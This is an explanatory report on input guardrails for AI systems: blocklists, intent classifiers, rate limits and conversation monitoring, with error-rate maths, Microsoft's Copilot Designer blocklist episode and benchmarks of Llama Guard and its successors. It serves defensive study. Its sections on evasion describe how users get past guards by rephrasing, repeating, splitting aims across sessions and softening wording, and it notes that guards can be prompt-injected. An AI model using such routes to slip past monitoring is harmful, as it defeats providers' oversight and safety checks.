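# Input guardrails for AI systems: blocklists, intent classifiers, rate limits and conversation-level monitoring

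## What input guardrails do and how their errors are measured

Input guardrails are controls that examine what people ask of an AI system and determine whether the request goes ahead. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a message, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that operate them forbid certain uses, including help with weapons, malware and fraud, and train the model to decline such requests. But users find ways of phrasing or structuring a request, known as jailbreaks, that get the forbidden help anyway, so providers add controls outside the main model. Input guardrails are among these controls, and they act on a single request or on the history of a user's requests.

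### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The provider's servers first check whether the account is in good standing and within its rate limit, which caps how many messages it can send per minute or day. They then compare the text with a blocklist, which may contain the word "poisonous". Next, an intent classifier scores how likely the message is to seek prohibited help. If none of these steps stops the message, it reaches the main model, which may still refuse because its developer trained it to refuse some requests.

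The answer may then pass through output checks, usually classifiers that score the model's text instead of the user's. Chatbots tend to show an answer word by word as the model generates it, which complicates the timing of these checks. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, describes two options. A provider can hold the answer back until the check is complete, which makes a slow system feel slower, or show the text at once and remove it if the check fails, by which time the user may have read it. A check on the user's message avoids this problem because the message is complete before the check begins.

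Microsoft, which sells access to AI models through its Foundry cloud service, filters messages and answers in real time and separately runs a later check that it calls abuse monitoring. When software finds signs of recurring abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's messages and answers for review. AI models normally do the review, and employees do it where necessary, confirming or correcting the automated classification.

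The rate limit, the blocklist and the intent classifier in this sequence are input guardrails. Log review also counts when it changes how the provider treats a user's later requests. Trained refusals and output checks are not input guardrails, because the refusals are part of the main model and the checks act on its answers. Microsoft uses "guardrail" more broadly, for any set of controls that specify a risk, the points at which to scan for it and the action to take. Those points include the model's output and an agent's exchanges with its tools. The order of the steps varies between products, and a small product may have only one or two. Large developers combine many safeguards so that if one fails, another may still work, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

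### Four kinds of input guardrail

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns whose presence triggers a refusal or a flag. The check only compares text, so it takes very little compute and anyone can find out afterwards which entry caused a refusal. But it ignores meaning, so it misses synonyms and catches harmless uses of a listed word, such as in a novel. FINOS expects static checks of this kind to catch only the simplest cases.

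An intent classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a request is to seek prohibited help. Many are language models trained or instructed for the task, usually called guard models. Since the score depends on the whole message, a reworded harmful request can still score high, and a harmless message containing an alarming word can score low. However, using a classifier means running a second model on every message. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each for one type of harm, over trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has to limit both the computing power these classifiers use and their interference with harmless use.

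A rate limit caps the number of requests, tokens or flagged attempts that one account, key or network address can make in a given time. The simplest rate limits ignore content and protect the service from overload. A cap on flagged attempts instead restricts how many times a person can try to get past the other guardrails. Anthropic advises businesses that build on Claude to warn, throttle or suspend customers who repeatedly break its rules.

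Conversation-level monitoring scores the whole conversation so far instead of the latest message alone. It is one form of stateful defence, which is any control that uses a record of earlier requests, whether from one conversation or several. Anthropic summarises interactions and analyses the summaries together to find conduct that breaks its rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Keeping such records takes storage and raises privacy questions that checking a single message does not.

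### What can follow a flag

When a guardrail flags a message, the provider chooses what to do. The mildest choice is to label the message and let it through, which Microsoft offers its customers as an alternative to blocking. A provider can also warn the user, slow the service down, or have a more restricted model answer. Anthropic sometimes adds instructions to the main model's prompt that steer the reply away from harm. The provider can also refuse to answer that message, or suspend the user so that they get no further answers.

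A guardrail can refer doubtful requests to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. One design tested in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares each new request with stored examples of permitted and forbidden requests. It converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close it is to each example. It decides very close matches immediately and sends the rest to a language model for a slower judgment.

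How severe a response should be depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged request is harmful, *B* the harm the response would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm the response would do to the user if it isn't. The response does more good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. At *p* = 10%, the harm prevented must be more than nine times the harm done by a mistake. A pause of a few seconds may well meet that condition. Suspension prevents more harm because it also stops later attempts, but it can take away a tool that someone's work depends on, so it usually requires better evidence.

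OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, describes increasingly severe responses to risky requests. The company may delay a reply while it runs further checks, which it calls an "initial, lower-consequence intervention". An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. OpenAI completely blocks an individual user only when it has high confidence that the user committed a violation. This caution makes sense because, according to the guide, OpenAI cannot currently undo such a block. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

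Severe responses are common. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About 3% of appeals therefore succeeded, but it is hard to infer an error rate from this figure because most banned users never appealed and the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions.

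### Thresholds and error rates

An intent classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the effect of this choice. They put a general-purpose decision model called Jev in front of a small language model and tested the pair on 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones written to look alarming. Without the filter, the language model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. With a filter that blocked every prompt scoring 0.5 or more, it answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts, and refusals of harmless ones rose to 10.8%.

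Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, because the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap. In this test, a question about how to choke an opponent in judo scored 0.88, while one about shooting a politician scored 0.47. Any threshold low enough to block the question about the politician also blocks the one about judo.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Either figure alone can mislead. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports on two detectors for prompt injection, a technique that plants instructions in the text a model processes. On data unlike their training data, one detector had a false positive rate of 4.2%, but its recall for harmful requests was zero. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless messages.

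AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate. The area equals the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers, but it does not measure the error rates at the particular threshold a provider uses.

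A provider can set two thresholds instead of one and refer prompts that score between them for a further check. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested this by letting through prompts that scored below 0.3, blocking those at 0.9 or above, and having Jev check the finished answers to the rest. Compared with a single threshold, this lowered refusals of harmless prompts to 4.0% but raised answers to harmful ones to 5.6%. At equal rates of mistaken refusal, the extra stage gave a modest gain that was not consistent on new data. The counts of harmful answers are somewhat too high because they include every reply that was not a refusal. In a sample of 40 such replies from the unfiltered model, six were safe.

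### Rare harm and false alarms

For the person who has to act on flags, the measure that matters most is precision, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful. Precision depends on the classifier and also on how common harm is in the first place, the base rate. Take 1,000,000 messages of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
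|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The classifier is right about 95% of harmful messages and 99.9% of harmless ones, yet precision is 95 out of roughly 1,095, or about 9%. A reviewer who opens the flagged messages finds ten or eleven harmless ones for each harmful one. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

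precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate, *f*. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while a false positive rate of 0.01% would raise it to 49%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Based on research on operators of power stations and other plants, he also doubted that people keep responding to an alarm that is wrong half the time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting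 on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

Test results can also overstate a guardrail's precision when the base rate of harmful prompts is higher in the test set than in ordinary traffic. In the Jev experiment, nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, and 97% of the prompts that the single-threshold filter blocked were harmful. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.1%. That estimate is too low for ordinary traffic, which should cause fewer false alarms than prompts written to look alarming, but 97% is not a reliable estimate either.

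False flags also accumulate on individual users. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a person who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once if the errors fall at random. In practice, the errors probably cluster on people such as toxicologists and security testers, who routinely write messages that look alarming. A run of flags on one account is therefore stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, but it is still compatible with honest work.

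### The same words for different purposes

Better classifiers would reduce these errors but not eliminate them, because a message doesn't always contain the information needed to judge it. A parent, a novelist or a poisoner could ask the question about cleaning products in identical words. A request to find the weaknesses in a login page could help an attacker as much as the page's owner. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company's safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

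*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests a related problem in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Its 1,000 records come in pairs with the same outward task, one honest and one with a hidden unethical aim, and each record stops before anything openly unethical happens. Human judges averaged 0.907 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall and precision, after the researchers removed those who did very badly. A general-purpose model, Gemma3-27B, scored 0.839, and three guard models scored between 0.175 and 0.261. Flagging every record would have scored 0.667, so the guard models must have missed most of the unethical cases. A sequence of steps can apparently contain clues to its purpose that no single step contains, and guard models built to catch explicit harm miss them.

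When the wording of a request is not enough to judge it, a provider can also consider other evidence, such as who sent it. OpenAI, for example, has a special access programme for life scientists who need less restricted models.

Guards on a model's output also face a theoretical limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies, no guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one, because no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. The proof does not establish how often errors occur in practice. Input guardrails have a more immediate problem, which is that they lack information about a request's purpose.

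### Three ways past a guardrail

To get past a guardrail, people can rephrase a request, repeat it or spread it across several messages. A rephrased request has the same aim, but its wording no longer matches the blocklist or now scores below the classifier's threshold. A check that depends less on wording counters this.

Repeated attempts can succeed because guardrails and models do not catch everything. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 14 attempts would have a just over 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A better classifier lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds, and rate limits and suspensions reduce the number of attempts, provided that the person cannot open another account.

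In spreading, an attacker divides the aim over several turns, conversations or accounts so that no single message reveals it. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, treat this as different in kind from repeating or rephrasing one request. In their experiments on attacks within a single conversation, success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the turns than on the length of the conversation or the number of queries. They distinguish three scopes of monitoring: the single turn, the whole session, and several sessions that the provider has linked together. Monitoring the whole session may reveal a gradual approach within one conversation. If an attacker splits a task across separate sessions and reassembles the pieces elsewhere, only monitoring across linked sessions can reveal it, and the provider must be able to tell that the sessions belong together.

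## Blocklists: the blocked prompt terms in Microsoft's Copilot Designer

Blocklists are the simplest input guardrails. In March 2024, Microsoft added one to Copilot Designer, days after an employee complained publicly about the images the tool produced. Copilot Designer generated images from written descriptions, using technology from OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3.

### The complaint and the blocked terms

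Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft who did not work on Copilot Designer, red-teamed it in his spare time, looking for ways to make it misbehave. He reported his findings in December 2023 and asked the company to withdraw the product, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Microsoft did not withdraw it, and on 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to the company's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator.

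*Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes Jones's letter, which warned that the tool added harmful content to images when the request was harmless. For example, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. CNBC reported that the tool also drew teenagers with assault rifles, underage drinking and drug use, and demons alongside terms about abortion rights. Jones thought the core problem was in OpenAI's model. He added that people making images through ChatGPT did not get the same results, because OpenAI had given ChatGPT different safeguards.

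By 8 March Microsoft had blocked prompts containing "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* also lists the misspelling "pro choce". Most of these details come from CNBC, but Stuff (2024) independently confirmed on 11 March that the tool refused the three correctly spelled terms. A reporter also tested two of the terms for Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*, asking for an image of "a pro choice person" and then of "a pro life person". Both requests returned a message that some words might be "automatically blocked" and that this sometimes happened to safe content by mistake.

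Another new message warned that further violations "may lead to automatic suspension of your access". A moderator's reply to Xiao Bo Gu (2025) on Microsoft's support forum describes such a lockout, which lasted an hour.

With the blocks in place, CNBC could still make pictures of car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces, and the prompt "automobile accident" still produced women in revealing clothes sitting on wrecked cars. When Windows Central's reporter tried the same prompt, the tool refused it. He then used the phrase in a polite full sentence and got several images, none of which showed the women. Some other control probably caused the refusal, because a list that searched prompts for "automobile accident" would have blocked both of his requests.

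The blocked terms were also a poor match for the complaint. Jones objected to what the model drew in response to harmless prompts, and "pro choice" is a harmless prompt. Blocking the phrase prevented some images of demons, but it also stopped people from using it to request a picture of a campaigner for a leaflet or a news story. The model could still add disturbing content in response to any prompt without a blocked term. Checking the finished image would have addressed that problem more directly.

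By the summer of 2026, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator had switched from OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own MAI-Image-2.5, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft non usa più i modelli di OpenAI per le immagini AI*. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 Model Card* describes filters on both prompts and output, and still lists violent and sexual images among the common risks of such models. Designer's image creator blocks a prompt that could lead to a harmful image and informs the user, according to an undated help page, Microsoft's *Copilot in PowerPoint image suggestions FAQ*. It is unclear whether Microsoft still blocks the terms from 2024.

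### How a blocklist matches text

Microsoft also sells a blocklist feature to other businesses as part of a moderation service called Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft considers the service's classifiers sufficient for most needs and offers lists for terms specific to a customer's product. A customer can store up to 10,000 terms, of up to 128 characters each, across all lists.

A blocklist check usually begins by converting the message to a standard form, which is called normalisation. The software may change capitals to lower case, reduce repeated spaces to one and replace hyphens with spaces, so that "Pro-Choice" and "pro choice" become identical. It may also replace look-alike characters, such as a 1 used for an i, or a Cyrillic letter that looks the same as a Latin one. Each change discards information, which can create false matches. For example, software that deletes all spaces to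 catch words typed with gaps between the letters will find "price" in "top rice".

Next, the software compares the normalised text with the list. The simplest method looks for an entry's exact characters anywhere in the message, even inside a longer word. Whole-word matching finds the entry only when it stands alone. Pattern matching uses regular expressions, a notation for describing many strings. A sample pattern in Microsoft's *Quickstart* matches "bias" with i or 1 as the second letter, a or @ as the third and s or $ as the fourth, so one entry covers eight spellings. Approximate matching finds any word within a set number of single-character changes from the entry. The table shows how each method might handle the entry "price" in lower-case text.

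| Method | Intended matches | Unrelated words it also matches | Variants it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters anywhere | price, prices | caprice | pr1ce, prce |
| Whole word | price | none | prices, pr1ce, prce |
| Whole-word pattern allowing 1 for i and a final s | price, prices, pr1ce | none | prce |
| Whole word, up to one character different | price, prices, pr1ce, prce | prize, pride, prince | pricing |

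"Pro choce" is one character away from "pro choice", so approximate matching could explain why Copilot Designer refused it. Someone at Microsoft could equally have added the misspelling by hand.

The last step is to act on a match. In Azure AI Content Safety, the customer chooses whether to end the analysis at a match or have the classifiers score the message as well. The second option lets the customer treat the match as one piece of evidence among several. In Foundry, customers can attach one list to users' prompts and another to the model's answers. If a prompt contains a match, the user gets an error with a request to reword it, while a match in an answer cuts the answer off.

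### Two kinds of error from one word

The *Quickstart* includes a small list of sales terms, "price" and "offer", and tests it on a sentence that advertises a copy of something "for the low price of $19.99". The list catches the sentence because of the word "price". Suppose the owner of a neighbourhood website uses this list to stop a chatbot from writing advertisements. A user who asks for a poem on the line "peace is worth any price" gets a refusal, which is a false positive. Another user asks for a notice reading "order your copy now, only $19.99" and gets the advertisement, which is a miss.

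The owner can fix the miss by adding "order" to the list, but then the list also catches a request to put names in alphabetical order. Because a single match is enough to flag a message, adding any entry can flag new messages but can't clear one already flagged. So as the list grows, recall and the false positive rate can only rise or stay the same.

Here is how that might look with invented figures for 1,000 messages, 100 of which ask for advertisements:

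| List | Advertisements flagged | Other messages flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| price | 40 | 20 | 40% | 2.2% | 67% |
| price, offer | 55 | 50 | 55% | 5.6% | 52% |
| price, offer, order | 70 | 110 | 70% | 12.2% | 39% |

Unlike the other two rates, precision can rise or fall. It rises only if the newly flagged messages contain a higher share of harmful ones than the messages already flagged. This becomes less likely as the list grows, because the owner will normally have added the words that most clearly indicate harm first, leaving only ambiguous ones.

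People who mistype a word mostly want the same things as people who type it correctly, so blocking "pro choce" will catch about the same mix of harmless and harmful requests as blocking "pro choice". Adding misspellings makes a list harder to evade, but it doesn't make a badly chosen word a better sign of harm.

Exceptions have the opposite effect. If the website's owner exempts the phrase "job offer" from a block on "offer", people can ask about their careers again, but a recruiter can also use the software to write an advertisement.

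### A measured comparison with learned guardrails

Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, measured how much a keyword list misses. They compared a list with three systems that use a language model to judge the conversation. They tested them on 652 conversations, half of them harmful, from ProsocialDialog, a collection of dialogues that people have labelled for safety.

Lattice, the researchers' own system, starts from 100 labelled conversations, uses a language model to draft written rules about what to flag, and tests them on simulated dialogues. It then broadens rules that miss harmful cases, narrows those that catch harmless ones and merges those that overlap. In the experiment, this process reduced 23 rules to six. The other two systems were Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia that the researchers ran on the same small language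 model as Lattice.

The researchers ranked the systems by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a system cannot score well by doing only one thing well.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 95% | 32% | 48% |
| Llama Guard | 98% | 50% | 66% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 82% | 93% | 87% |
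| Lattice | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Lattice scored 43 percentage points above the keyword list, almost entirely because the list missed about two thirds of the harmful conversations. The conversations it did flag were nearly always harmful.

The real gap may be smaller than this test suggests. All five authors work for Distyl AI, the company that developed Lattice. They give four examples from the keyword list ("suicide", "kill", "violence" and "abuse") but not its length or how they chose the words. Lattice had also learned from 100 conversations in the same part of ProsocialDialog as the test, and the paper describes no similar tuning for the list. A longer list built from those 100 conversations would have made the comparison fairer.

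Even so, a better list would probably not have closed the gap. Some of the behaviour that Lattice's rules cover, such as hiding important information from clients, has no typical vocabulary. NeMo Guardrails scored 39 points above the list without any of Lattice's learning, so most of the advantage seems to come from having a capable language model read the conversation. Llama Guard scored much lower, which suggests that using a language model is not enough on its own.

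The ranking also depends on how common harmful conversations are. The published figures imply that the keyword list flagged a little under 2% of the harmless conversations and Lattice about 10%. If only one conversation in 100 were harmful and these rates stayed the same, the list's F1 would be about 21% and Lattice's about 15%. The list would still miss two thirds of the harmful conversations, so a provider that cares most about catching them would prefer Lattice. But that provider would refuse or review about one harmless conversation in ten, which few could accept.

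### Where lists are still the right tool

A blocklist works well for content that has one fixed form. Code names of unreleased products and leaked passwords are good entries, because a paraphrase of either is no longer the secret. So are links known to lead to malware, since a reworded address no longer leads to the same page. But criminals can set up new addresses, so someone has to keep the list up to date.

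Lists are also useful in an emergency. An edit to a list in Azure AI Content Safety usually takes effect within five minutes, and Microsoft blocked the Copilot Designer terms within two days of Jones's letters. Retraining an image model or building a new classifier generally takes much longer. A crude block can be reasonable in the meantime, as long as someone removes it afterwards. Each entry in an Azure list has an optional description, which could record the reason for the block and a date to reconsider it.

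Finally, lists suit rules that an organisation must be able to audit. When text matches an entry, Azure AI Content Safety returns the name of the list and the entry itself. A bank that forbids its chatbot to discuss a particular share can show an auditor the rule, the date it took effect and every message it stopped. A classifier's score is harder to explain. But the record helps users only if the provider shares it with them. Windows Central's reporter received a message that did not identify the blocked words, so he could only guess which part of his request had caused the refusal.

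## Guard models: Llama Guard and its successors

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 for anyone to download and adapt, and later guard models from Meta and other companies work in much the same way.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built *Llama Guard* from Llama 2, an ordinary language model with seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each check, the model receives a prompt with four parts. The first specifies whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's replies. The second lists and describes the hazard categories. There were originally six: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and suicide and self-harm. The third part is the conversation, and the fourth specifies the answer format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe"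 it lists the categories that the conversation violates.

This verdict also provides a score, which is the probability that the first token is "unsafe". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens. The score is only a rough guide to the real chance of harm. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, the later Llama Guard 3's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average.

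To train the model, Inan and colleagues started with the opening messages of conversations published by Anthropic. A Llama model wrote replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled 13,997 pairs of messages and replies. About half of the messages were safe, and only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm. The researchers trained on three quarters of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply whatever list it received, so a pharmacy could remove controlled substances from its list without retraining the model.

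The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1.0 is perfect. On their own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847, just below OpenAI's 0.856, and adding two to four examples per category to the prompt raised its score to 0.872. On ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots, Llama Guard scored 0.626, which was still the best result of the three systems tested. ToxicChat defines harm differently, which may explain part of the drop, but later researchers also found that guard models do best on data that resembles their training data.

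Inan and colleagues warned that their training examples were all in English. They also noted that a guard model is itself a language model, so instructions hidden in a message might change how it classifies that message.

### Later guard models

The table gives the sizes of the main successors. Most of the figures come from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model appears in *AprielGuard* (2025).

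| Guard model | Year | Built on | Parameters | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 13,997 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 | 8 billion | not stated |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 8 billion and 1 billion | not stated |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Llama 4 | 12 billion | not stated |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | 1.19 million |
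| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | gpt-oss | 20 and 120 billion | not stated |

Meta mainly widened the range of content that Llama Guard could judge. Llama Guard 3 uses 14 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta trained it in eight languages, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. Meta trained a separate version for images on human-written and synthetic examples. People or a much larger Llama model labelled them, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*. Llama Guard 4 judges text and images and runs on a single graphics processor, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* describes the model's training data as human-annotated examples in several languages, along with examples containing several images.

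The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on about 85 times as many examples as were used for the first Llama Guard. It comes in two forms. The generative form, which is all an input guardrail needs, writes a verdict on a finished message, as Llama Guard does. The streaming form judges a reply while the main model is still writing it, so the provider can stop a harmful answer partway through.

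OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in policy. The provider writes its own rules and includes them in the prompt, and the model reasons about them in text before giving a verdict. The provider can therefore change the policy just by editing the prompt. The reasoning takes extra computation, although the smaller model limits this by using only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. Anyone testing the model must also supply a policy, as AprielGuard did, so the results depend partly on that policy.

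### Accuracy in recent comparisons

*Safety-Flag* compared four guard models with general-purpose language models on the same examples.

| Model | False positive rate | Harmful examples missed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis, 7 billion | 18.7% | 16.7% |

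The general-purpose models flagged about a third of the harmless examples, so asking a capable chatbot whether a message is harmful can be a poor substitute for using a guard model. The guard models differed mostly in their balance of false alarms and missed harmful examples. Llama Guard 3 raised few false alarms but missed a third of the harmful examples, while WildGuard missed far fewer but raised nearly three times as many false alarms. Some guard models may have had an advantage because their training data overlapped with parts of the benchmark.

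Newer versions of Llama Guard have not clearly become better at judging text. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 both caught between 63% and 64% of harmful requests, and the older model had the higher F1. *Exstill* (2026) found that a four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model had a higher F1 than both Llama Guard 4 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, on prompts in English and in five other languages. Both papers introduce their own guards, but there is no obvious reason for bias in how they compare competing ones.

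Guard models are fairly quick. In the tests for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a typical check took 63 milliseconds with the larger version of Llama Guard 3 and 86 with Llama Guard 4.

### How rewording a request affects guard models

All these results depend on how the test prompts are worded. Someone who wants a day off could ask how to lie to a manager about being ill, or ask what people usually say when they call in sick. The purpose is the same, but the second question is less explicit.

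In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured the effect of this difference. He took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. Language models and human annotators checked that the purpose stayed the same. He set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary messages to a chatbot, and used that threshold for all three versions.

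| Guard model | Indirect requests flagged | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The main model in the experiment, Google's Gemma 4, had the same weakness. It answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. In 86% of these cases, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful. Llama Guard 3 let through 321 of the 344, and the best guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 153.

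A guard adds protection only when it blocks a request that the main model would have answered. Among the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those Gemma refused but only 4% of those it answered. Ordinary recall counts both groups equally, so it overstates the guard's usefulness. AUROC can also be misleading. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.85 on the indirect requests but flagged only 40% of them at the chosen threshold.

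Other settings helped only a little. When Karne loosened the thresholds until the guards flagged 10% of ordinary messages, the guards still missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. Running two monitors together was hardly better than using the best one with a looser threshold, because they tended to miss the same requests.

The likely cause is shortcut learning. In most training sets, harmful examples state their purpose openly, so a classifier can get good results by treating explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this by changing the numbers that Qwen3Guard computes internally as it processes a request. He calculated the average difference in those numbers between indirect and blunt requests, then added it while the guard processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text stayed the same. A difference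 calculated from harmless requests alone raised it to 96%, so much of what he had added was bluntness rather than harm. Karne treats this as supporting evidence rather than proof because he tried it on only one guard.

Guards can also catch fewer attacks in some languages than in others. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* tested guards on English and Russian versions of the same 4,417 prompt-injection attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught 71% in English and 60% in Russian, which is not one of its eight training languages. Llama Guard 4 fell from 66% to 53%. The drop is avoidable, since a guard that Nvidia built on a Llama model the same size as Llama Guard 3 caught 85% in English and 87% in Russian.

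Users can also disguise a request with euphemisms or coded language. Converting text to a standard form, as blocklist software does, can undo odd spellings but cannot reveal that an ordinary phrase has a second meaning. *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "selling personal information", which might appear in a report condemning the trade or in an offer to take part in it. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a detector's recall for abuse fell from 60.1% to 25.3% when the meaning depended on previous messages. Guards that score whole conversations can use that context, but their performance also varies with the source of the text. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) found that the AUROC of the smallest Llama Guard 3 fell from about 1.0 on synthetic conversations to 0.695 on human-written ones,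 while Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.997.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

The same shortcut can make a guard flag harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal. Researchers measure it by giving a guard or model safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and reporting the share it flags or refuses. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) contains 250 harmless prompts that include alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) contains safe requests on sensitive subjects, often phrased indirectly. *Omni-UBench* (2026), which tests guards for text, images, audio and video, also found them too sensitive to superficial features of language.

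A low score on one of these tests does not rule out false alarms on other harmless text. At Karne's threshold, Qwen3Guard flagged only 0.4% of the XSTest prompts, so it had evidently learned to allow harmless uses of "kill". After he trained it further on harmful requests in their original wording, it flagged 13.7% of the XSTest prompts but only 0.6% of ordinary harmless messages. A provider that tested the guard only on ordinary traffic would have missed this increase.

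These prompts, like the harmless prompts in the Jev experiment, are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. So the benchmarks are most useful for comparing versions of a guard and for finding the features that cause it to misclassify prompts.

### What retraining restores

Developers can train a guard on reworded attacks, a form of adversarial training. Karne divided his requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing, and trained Qwen3Guard on several training sets. In the table, recall is the share of indirect test requests that the guard flagged, counting only those that Gemma answered. The last column gives average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

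| Added training data | Recall | Harmless indirect requests flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Recall on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings each | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus safe OR-Bench prompts | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

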